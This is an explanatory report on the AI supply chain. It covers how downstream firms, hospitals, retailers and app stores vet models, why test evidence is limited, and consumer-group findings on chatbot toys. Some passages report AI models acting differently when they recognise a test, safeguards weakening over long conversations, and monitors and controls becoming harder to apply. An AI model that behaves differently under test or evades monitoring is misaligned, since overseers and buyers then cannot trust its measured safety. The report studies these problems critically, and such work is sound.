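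Kuehnert and colleagues still found the sheets useful for starting a conversation. When asked about poor operating conditions, one vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". A city can reply by describing its own use and asking again. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so the city can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. A privacy specialist in one city said a vendor had given an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap.

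These scores measure what vendors wrote down, and a vendor might say more in a private meeting. Most of the vendors interviewed had fewer than 50 employees, and larger ones may answer differently. The researchers, who volunteered in the coalition throughout the project, advised it not to certify a product's quality based on a FactSheet alone. They would add independent audits, trial runs or tests of the system.

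### Explanations passed from firm to firm

Information can also become less accurate as it moves along the chain, even if every firm is honest. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring tool. One company's software extracts the text of a CV, a second company's model rates the candidate, and a third company's tool recommends whether to hire. An employer that has to explain a rejection can study the last model but must rely on the other firms to explain theirs.

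The explanations in this case are estimates of how much a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. Firms in a chain can combine their estimates by multiplying them. If an extra year of experience raises a candidate's rating by 2 points, and each point raises the hiring score by 3, the extra year raises the hiring score by 6. But if both firms overestimate by 20%, giving 2.4 and 3.6, the combined estimate is 8.64, which is 44% too high.

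Hopkins and colleagues proved a general version of this for a straight chain of *d* models. The expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

C^(d−1) × E + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2))

Here E is the expected squared error in the first firm's explanation. C and K are constants that depend on how noisy the firms' estimates are and how strongly the models respond to their inputs. If C is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. They also showed that the errors do grow this fast in the worst case.

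They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data, and compared the combined explanation with one computed with access to every model. The two explanations agreed less as the chain got longer and as each firm had more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation to reverse a rejection would also have had to change more about herself than necessary.

The formula covers one precise kind of explanation, and language model developers rarely pass on anything so exact. A hospital can't use it to work out how much is missing from an integrator's summary of a developer's system card. Hopkins and colleagues suggest caution with any information passed along this way. That seems sensible, but it goes further than their proof. One fix is to let the last firm query the earlier models directly, but this can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each explanation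 and raise the firm's API costs by several orders of magnitude.

### When the model changes after approval

A hospital that approves a scribe in March may be using a different model by June, most often because the developer has updated it. Hopkins and colleagues add that a downstream firm may be unable to reverse the effects of an update by changing its own part of the system, so its only remedy may be to switch suppliers. All 13 developers in the transparency index published change logs, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no *versioning protocol* (rules for how they label versions and when they retire them). Wan and colleagues warn that these companies' customers may struggle to make sure they are using the right version.

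The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Services such as OpenRouter give customers a single connection to models run by many hosts, and may send consecutive requests to different hosts. Hosts choose their own settings, and some save money by *quantising* the model (storing its weights less precisely), but the model's name on the invoice doesn't change.

A dishonest host could answer with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard to catch. The customer can't see the model's weights or the host's servers. The host can swap models on a random minority of requests, so that most replies are genuine, or try to evade the standard tests a customer might run.

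Even a little substitution could matter. Suppose the genuine model leaves an allergy out of one summary in 300 and a cheaper one leaves it out of one in 30. If the host sends a tenth of the requests to the cheaper model, the overall rate rises to about one in 158, nearly double the genuine model's rate.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this kind of partial substitution. An honest host may change how randomly the model picks its words or add a system prompt, and either change makes the replies look unusual. These changes shift the whole batch of replies together, whereas a different model produces individual replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any randomness setting. The test looks for those individual replies. The evaluation covered 143,955 responses from 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it and from six substitute models. The paper reports that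 other methods, when required to tolerate the same honest variation, could not detect 10% substitution at all from 200 requests.

This is progress for customers of open-weight models, who can obtain a genuine copy and measure how likely it would be to produce each reply. A firm that rents a closed model has no such copy. Neither work establishes how often hosts cheat. The 26 services were honest and were included to check the test for false positives.

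Integrators usually protect against unwanted updates by using a *pinned version*, which means they ask the host for one dated copy of the model instead of the name that always leads to the newest. When the developer releases an update, the integrator can try it on sample consultations before any hospital receives it. If the makers of the scribe that began omitting allergies had done this, they would at least have had a chance to notice the omissions.

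Pinning a model version only postpones the change, because developers retire old versions. A pinned model also keeps known faults that newer versions correct, and the host may still alter the filters or instructions around it. With a closed model, the customer has to trust that the host is running the version it promised. An integrator using an open-weights model can check the file by computing a *hash*, a short code that will almost certainly differ if even one number in the file has changed.

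The hospital doesn't usually choose the model version, because the integrator holds the account with the host. But the hospital could require the integrator to name the version in the contract and give notice before changing it. The hospital would then know which version it had approved.

### Terms that restrict testing

Contracts can also restrict what a firm learns about a model or shares with others. A supplier's terms might forbid customers to probe the model for weaknesses, to work out how it was built, or to publish test results without permission. Every developer in the transparency index publishes its terms of use, so an integrator can check for such clauses before signing.

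The index also scores developers on whether they disclose their policy on taking legal action against outsiders who test their models in good faith. A promise not to sue such testers is called a *safe harbour*. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned no points in the section that covers this, so none of them had disclosed an adequate policy. A cautious hospital might therefore test their models less thoroughly.

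A ban on publishing results does the most damage when harm is rare. If 40 hospitals use the same scribe and none may share its findings, each has to discover on its own that the scribe omits allergies. A hospital that finds two omissions might put them down to bad luck, but 80 across the group would be hard to dismiss. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that public bodies share their experiences as buyers, which they can do only if their contracts allow it.

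Developers do have a good reason to keep some findings private for a while, because a published method for getting round a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the problem. A narrower clause could delay publication of such methods while still letting hospitals test the scribe and warn one another about its mistakes.

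## What can a downstream firm's own tests find, and what do they miss?

A firm whose contract lets it test a system has some advantages over the developer. It can try the system on the real task, with its own staff and data, and can often compare its answers with what happened later. A hospital can do this without seeing the model's weights. The best-known example is software that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail.

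### A hospital checks its sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a fairly simple statistical formula, not a chatbot, but Epic kept the formula private, so hospitals had to trust that it was accurate or measure its accuracy themselves.

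Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

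At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were right. Patients most need an alert when their doctors have not yet noticed the sepsis, but the model flagged only 183 people with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives researcher Karandeep Singh's explanation for the tool's lower accuracy. Epic had used billing records to identify sepsis cases, and had dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way predicts the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh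 said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

The test was useful partly because of the hospital's data and partly because the researchers chose their own definition of success. If they had used Epic's definition, their result might have been much closer to Epic's. They could run the test without knowing how the model worked, but they needed its past scores, the patients' later records and people who could analyse both. A university hospital has these, but a small clinic may not.

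### The second version, at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The old version kept running silently after the switch, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. For each health system, they also found the score at which the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

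| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that are right at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the company's figures held up. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 (the researchers cite a video call with its staff), and two of the four health systems had higher AUCs. The new version outperformed the old one at all four. Local fine-tuning may explain some of the improvement, but Epic had also changed the type of model and fixed earlier problems with its method.

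The table also shows why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's test. If Michigan had set its alerts at Emory's score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

Even with the same data, the result depends heavily on how the tester counts. The AUCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues counted every 15-minute score separately, Emory's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and Michigan's from 0.82 to 0.72. They also followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was ready. That removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so we can learn little from the results about patients who arrived already very ill.

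Outside tests show that some vendor figures are accurate and others are too high. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside tests of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Three tools did worse than Epic had reported: the original sepsis model, one that predicts readmissions and one for end-of-life care. A fourth, which warns of deteriorating patients, scored 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. A hospital with only the vendor's documents could not have known which of the four to doubt. Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. In one of the studies, the original sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

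### How many clean tests are enough?

A hospital that treats thousands of patients will see many cases of sepsis, so it can measure how often a sepsis alarm is wrong. Many of the failures people worry about in language models are much rarer, so a test may find none.

Suppose a system fails at a rate *p*, and each test is an independent try. The chance that *n* tests in a row show no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5%:

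(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
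| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

(The 3/*n* shortcut is a little too high for ten tests, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

People who work with language models often look at far fewer outputs than this. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers, who often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for what a prompt produces. One, however, had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in search of unusual behaviour.

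If the medical scribe leaves drug allergies out of one summary in 300, a tester who reads ten summaries has a 97% chance of missing the fault, and one who reads 100 still has a 72% chance. With 1,000 summaries, the chance falls below 4%. Somebody has to compare each summary with the consultation, and at five minutes each, 1,000 summaries take about 83 hours, which a hospital could manage. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries and 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 people working for a year. The hospital would have to repeat the tests after a major update to the model.

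Testers can find a fault with far fewer tests if they know what to look for. If one patient in ten has a drug allergy, an AI scribe that omits an allergy from one summary in 300 does so for one allergic patient in 30. Testing 100 consultations with allergic patients is then about as good as testing 1,000 ordinary ones. Local knowledge helps because doctors know which omissions are dangerous, but it doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought of.

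All of this assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose a tenth of the scribe's consultations take place at night in a noisy emergency department, where it fails 3% of the time, and the rest take place in daytime clinics, where it never fails. Its overall failure rate is 0.3%, but daytime tests would never reveal it. Tests that repeat each other also provide less evidence. If ten people each choose one request and try it 100 times, the results are better evidence about those ten requests than about the thousands of others that users will make.

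Large developers face this difficulty too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that most safety tests before release provide little evidence about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too little and are unrepresentative. The paper's method runs a new model on real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that these conversations are anonymised and that the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in trials with GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to the company's other safety checks.

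An integrator could test an update by replaying old consultations, if patients' consent and its contracts allow it to keep them. This works well for a scribe, because the recording is finished before the model starts, but less well for a chatbot, because the patient in an old conversation can't answer new questions generated by the updated model.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, each batch taking less than ten minutes. The tests caught cases where the agents' behaviour had got worse, failed attempts to use the bank's software tools, and a server set up without a component the agents needed to use those tools. Faults like these tend to show up in a large share of conversations, so 100 conversations are enough to find them. Even if a batch shows no failures, the true failure rate could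 still be 3%. Nubank also evaluates its agents with live customers before it decides what to deploy.

### Finding the fault without finding the cause

Even a test that finds a failure may leave a firm unsure what to fix. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly through API access, for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026).

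These teams relied mainly on human judgement. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers. Twelve started with "vibe checks", informal trials of the product to see whether the answers seemed right. Thirteen used some kind of automated test, but none had run a full public benchmark suite on a product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes.

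The researchers defend vibe checks as a sensible response to an unpredictable technology. They are partly right, because a person who reads the output can notice a problem that nobody planned to measure. One team did not learn that its chatbot was patronising until a young Black woman tried it and told them. But these checks are a poor way to estimate how often something goes wrong, and the arithmetic above applies to them as it does to any other test.

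Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning test results into improvements. A product built on a language model has many adjustable parts, including the system prompt, the model, and the search tool that fetches documents for the model. A low score for the whole product doesn't show which part caused it. One data scientist said the cause may be a combination of six things, and that finding it takes a separate set of tests.

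The allergies could be missing because the speech recognition got the name of a drug wrong, the system prompt includes an instruction to keep summaries short, the search tool didn't fetch the patient's allergy list, or the updated model summarises differently. If the integrator has an old and a new version of each of these four parts, there are 16 combinations. To be fairly sure of seeing a failure that happens once in 300 summaries, it would need to check about 1,000 summaries for each combination, or 16,000 in all. Using only consultations with allergic patients would reduce the total to about 1,600. The developer may also have already retired the old model, in which case the integrator can no longer run half of the combinations.

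For a gatekeeper, it matters even more whether a bad result would stop the launch. One participant had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly, and nobody answered. Another described teams that received bad results late in development and launched anyway, promising to deal with the problem later. The same person's better method was to list the outcomes the team wanted to avoid, turn each into a requirement, and link every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which one the product had not met.

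Nineteen people recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences can't represent the whole industry, and testing tools have probably improved since early 2025. Separating causes is likely to stay difficult for longer, because these products combine parts from several firms.

### Faults between the parts

Sometimes no single part is at fault. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most evaluations examine either the model alone or the finished application as a sealed box, and so overlook how the parts affect one another. They imagine an employer's mental health chatbot:

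1. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed".
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
3. Another company's software reads all this and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
4. The system passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply.
5. The employee, who was having a stressful afternoon, now has a formal report on file.

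Every part of this system might pass its own test, because the database found relevant messages, the classifier reacted to a worrying set of them, and the language model followed the plan it received. A test of the whole chatbot could reveal the overreaction if someone thought to try a mild complaint from an employee who had just had a busy month, but it wouldn't show which firm should make which change.

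Neumann and Singh illustrate their argument with an invented example, so they give no estimate of how common such faults are. They want these interactions tested in addition to the model. Their case is probably strongest for AI agents, which can choose their tools while they work. An integrator may test an agent with one set of tools and find that it later uses another. The Nubank simulation shows how hard it is to test everything. It deliberately stops when the agent calls a tool, and tools that would change a customer's account return made-up responses. It can therefore show that an agent asked for the wrong payment, but not what the bank's real payment system would have done with the request.

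The integrator is usually best placed to test the parts together because it combined them, but it may never learn why another firm's part has started to behave differently.

### Risks that integrators add

Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests. An integrator that fine-tunes a model can weaken those refusals without meaning to. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless data made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, although fine-tuning on harmful examples had a much larger effect. Both models are now very old, and the effect in current models may be larger or smaller.

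An integrator could easily miss such a loss. Suppose it fine-tunes a model on doctors' notes, tests the summaries and finds that they have improved. It doesn't test whether the new version will give dangerous advice, because the scribe is only meant to summarise recordings. The weakness may cause no trouble while that is the scribe's only use, but it becomes serious if a later version lets doctors or patients type their own questions.

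An integrator can check whether fine-tuning made a model less safe by running the same safety tests before and after. This takes much less expertise than designing safety tests, but the integrator still needs tests to run, and developers seldom publish enough detail for others to repeat theirs. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service could run the tests itself and give the customer the results.

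Fine-tuning isn't always dangerous. In the sepsis study, all four health systems adapted the new version to their own patients before using it. But a sepsis model does only one task, and the hospitals measured how well it did that. A general-purpose model has many abilities and safeguards that an integrator's tests never cover.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models often recognise that they are being tested and occasionally change their behaviour in response, according to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026).

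A thousand clean tests put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the tests. If the model can tell the two apart and acts differently, more tests only give a more precise measure of how it behaves when tested. This problem affects everyone who tests AI, including the developer. Access to the weights and training data doesn't remove it, because the developer still has to infer from observed cases how the model will behave in unobserved ones.

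Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real work, although people often assume that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests for agents with the same models' decisions in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its score substantially if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it substantially if it was not. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a buyer who sees only the score can't tell which.

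A deployer may have a small advantage here. A hospital can run an AI scribe on real consultations while doctors keep writing their own notes, so that no one relies on the scribe's version. Such a trial looks much more like real use than a set of invented questions does, because it differs from real use only in what happens to the scribe's notes afterwards.

### Shared tests, outside testers and monitoring

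Hospitals could share the work of testing. If 40 hospitals each checked 1,000 summaries from the same version of a scribe and found no failures, pooling the 40,000 results would lower the highest plausible failure rate from 0.3% to 0.0075%, or 75 in a million. No hospital could easily check that many alone. But the sepsis results suggest some caution, because an average across hospitals can hide one where the tool works badly. Each hospital would still need a smaller test of its own, aimed at whatever makes it unusual.

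A shared set of test questions has other weaknesses. Once it is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. The practitioners who dismissed public benchmarks did so because the questions had little to do with their products. Medical scribes are similar enough that hospitals could write a useful common test, with recordings of different accents, people talking at once, and patients who mention an allergy in the middle of an unrelated story. A common test covering every product that uses a language model would be much harder to write.

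Outside experts can examine things that customers can't. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to have staff spend six weeks at the company reviewing how well its internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer visit, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge how far to trust a favourable report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that they don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

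An integrator could use such reports to choose between developers. But the reports cover the developer's models and methods, and work done at OpenAI's offices won't include checking whether a scribe used in Leeds keeps penicillin in its summary. To have that checked, hospitals would have to hire their own tester or persuade the integrator to pay for one. University researchers sometimes do this work for free, as they did with Epic's sepsis model, but the Michigan results came out three years after its release.

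Monitoring after release covers real cases, and far more of them than any test before release. But suppose a group of hospitals produces 200,000 summaries a month and the scribe makes a dangerous omission in one out of 10,000, or 20 a month. Reviewers who check a random 1% of the summaries would have only an 18% chance each month of catching at least one of these omissions. On average, they would take five months to catch the first, and by then about 100 patients would have a dangerous gap in their notes.

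A program that compares every summary with the patient's recorded allergies could do much better, and might flag the first omission on the day it happens. Again, this works only if somebody has thought to look for that fault and the allergy is already in the record. Another AI model used as the monitor would cover a wider range of faults, but it would need testing too. Several of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are also weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

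OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods that the company uses together, and where each falls short: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A hospital can run modest versions of the first two with its own staff and patients. The audits take skills that few hospitals have, and their most useful findings may concern the model itself, which the hospital can't change.

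## Do intermediaries check AI systems in practice?

Few firms publish what they tested before agreeing to sell or use an AI system, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders, such as consumer groups, academics and government auditors, who examined systems already on sale or in use.

### The Kumma bear

FoloToy, a Singapore-based toymaker, sold a $99 stuffed bear called Kumma containing a microphone and a speaker. When a child talked to the bear, it sent the words over the internet to a language model and read out the reply. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a web page. In the terms used here, FoloToy was an integrator. It sold Kumma through its own website, so no shop could vet the bear first.

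The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has reported on dangerous toys every year for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group bought Kumma and three other AI toys. One toy could not hold an internet connection. The researchers asked the other three where to find knives, pills and matches, and raised sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

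Two of the toys mostly avoided answering these questions, but both gave some information. Miko 3, a small robot, suggested looking for matches "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace" when its user's age was set to five. Kumma did much worse, saying where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In long conversations, it also discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced ones the researcher had not mentioned.

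A shop assistant who tried the bear for five minutes could have found the answer about knives, but probably not the sexual conversations, because in brief exchanges Kumma tended to give a little information about an adult topic and then change the subject. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, so FoloToy could have known to test long conversations before it sold the bear.

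Before PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, OpenAI told the group that its policies require firms using its models to "keep minors safe", and that it monitors its services for violations. Within days of publication, OpenAI cut off FoloToy. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only its Kumma teddy bear, then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit of the whole range, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* reported that the bear stayed on the company's website for a while, marked as sold out.

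OpenAI's suspension could not have fixed everything PIRG found. The bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the researchers had switched it to a model from Mistral, a French developer, and OpenAI had no control over that model. Only FoloToy could change the bear's behaviour on every model it offered.

FoloToy put Kumma back on sale within weeks. According to The National (2025), PIRG said the company had changed the toy after an internal audit. Buyers cannot easily judge a company's audit of itself, but PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report. This time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

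Another toymaker, Alilo, had a different result from its review. The company sells a talking plastic bunny for children as young as three. After the bunny gave PIRG sexually explicit answers in 2025, Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again, and also said where to find bleach, batteries and knives. Both companies had promised to check their products, but parents could not have known from the promises alone which company to believe.

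Like PIRG, Common Sense Media tested AI toys, covering three of them, including Miko 3, in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children and rated the risk of such toys "unacceptable". None of these testers had a role in the supply chain, and all of them had to wait until they could get a finished toy.

### Do developers screen toymakers?

The Kumma case raises the question of why OpenAI accepted FoloToy as a customer. In March 2026 PIRG tested how five developers screen firms that want to build on their models. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear on three of the five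 platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

All these developers restrict children's use of their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI set the minimum age at 13, and Anthropic at 18. Google forbids other firms to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys described online as running on Google's Gemini.

A question on a sign-up form is a weak check, because a dishonest toymaker can lie, but it would give the developer a list of customers who say they are making children's products. R.J. Cross of PIRG thought a developer should have at least that. PIRG's brief experiment also provides little evidence about what happens after sign-up. OpenAI said that it runs automated classifiers to detect harm to minors, but the experiment could not measure how well they work.

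A suspension may also be hard to enforce. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI said FoloToy remained banned. FoloToy may have advertised falsely or opened an account under another name. Neither a parent nor a shop that wanted to stock the bear could find out which model was answering the child.

### What the shops did

Kumma was sold without a retailer, but Walmart, Target, Kohl's and Amazon were selling Miko 3 when PIRG tested it in 2025. Any of these companies could have asked the toy about matches, but none is known to have done so.

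On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but elsewhere gave its age range as 16 to 18. Daily Voice reports that one listing aimed at three-year-olds was for a plush bunny that could link to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not allow anyone under 13 to use.

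These contradictions matter more to the question of gatekeeping than the toys' conversations do, because a retailer may not know how to test a language model but can easily compare two parts of its own product page. A simple program could have flagged every listing that gave conflicting ages. Amazon evidently either had no such check or did not act on its results.

Amazon first replied that it requires vendors' products to comply with the law. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that nine days after the letter, Amazon was removing most children's chatbot toys. By then NBC News had run its own tests, in which a plush cat described historical atrocities in graphic detail. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) adds that Walmart and Macy's had also stopped selling AI toys. eBay had not done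 so when Amazon acted.

Amazon now says that brands selling AI toys must get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said it was unclear how this approval would work and that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". The approval process will be a meaningful check if Amazon tests long conversations with the toys, or makes brands pay an independent laboratory to do so, but Amazon will learn little if it only collects declarations from the brands.

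The removals do not appear to be based on testing each product. Fairplay's list of brands that lost listings includes Miko and Curio, whose toys had much stronger safeguards than Kumma in 2025. Amazon may have had other reasons, since PIRG found in 2026 that Curio's toy rocket listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. But a seller that could not tell the good toys from the bad ones would also drop most of the category.

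Retailers are used to safety tests with measurable limits. For example, American law limits the lead in a children's toy to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) reports the Toy Association's statement that toys must meet more than 100 federal standards and tests, including a children's privacy law. None of these gives retailers a standard for judging what an AI toy bear may say after 40 minutes of use. Retailers in California will soon not have to make that judgement, because a state law will ban sales of these toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

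But sellers may not check even when the rules are clear. Murray and colleagues also bought recalled toys in 2025, although it is illegal for anyone to sell them. A seller only has to compare its stock with a public list to catch a recalled toy.

### Apps that passed review

Apple and Google examine every app before they list it. Apple says it rejected about 1.9 million of the 7.7 million submissions it reviewed in 2024. This shows that an intermediary can reject products on a large scale when it controls the only convenient route to customers.

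Some apps that plainly break the rules still get through review. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. Its researchers tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women and found 55 on Google's store and 47 on Apple's, many on both. Both companies have rules against such content. Apple then removed 28 apps, and Google suspended several.

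The researchers found the apps by searching the stores for words such as "nudify", so the stores could have done the same. Together, the apps had more than 700 million downloads and had earned about $117 million, of which the stores normally take a share. The download figure overstates how many people wanted to undress someone, because some of the apps also do ordinary photo editing.

This mixture of uses also makes apps hard to review. An app that swaps the clothes in a photograph may look like a fashion tool to a reviewer who tries it on a coat. Its maker can also alter the model on its own servers after approval, changing what the app does without submitting a new version. A store that reviews only the submitted version will miss this. The watchdog's count doesn't include similar apps that reviewers rejected, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for the review.

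OpenAI's GPT Store lists customised versions of ChatGPT that users have made by adding instructions and documents. For *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), David Rodriguez and colleagues sent automated test prompts to 782 of them and used a language model to judge whether the replies broke OpenAI's rules. They chose chatbots for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, where violations seemed likely. Of these chatbots, 58.7% gave at least one reply that broke the rules.

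The rate for the whole store is presumably lower, because the researchers picked risky areas and counted a single bad reply as a failure. Still, OpenAI almost certainly had the expertise to run this test, since it had built the underlying model, written the rules and set up the store. Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the customised chatbots with the underlying models and found that most of the violations came from the models. A reviewer who reads only the creator's instructions for a chatbot would miss those violations.

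### Warnings on a model-sharing site

Hugging Face is a website that hosts more than two million AI models, which people publish and download. Security companies scan the files on its behalf and flag dangerous ones. A common danger comes from an old file format that can store program code along with a model's weights. If an attacker has hidden code in the file, that code runs as soon as someone loads the model.

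In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar examined what happens after a scanner flags a model. They started with 16,977 models that a scanning database had flagged by January 2026. They searched for the models' exact names in public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, and looked for software packages, applications and fine-tuned models based on the models.

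| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One of these models, a sentiment classifier, has more than 655,000 downloads. It appears in 449 software projects and 82 hosted applications, and people have fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of those 24 use a safer file format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so somebody who downloads one may see no warning.

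The researchers also analysed how programmers use flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding files written only for testing. They used a program to find code patterns that recur across many files, such as passing a model's name straight into the command that loads it. None of the recurring patterns included a step to verify where the model came from or make it safe to load. Some programmers had switched on a setting that lets code from the model's page run on their computers.

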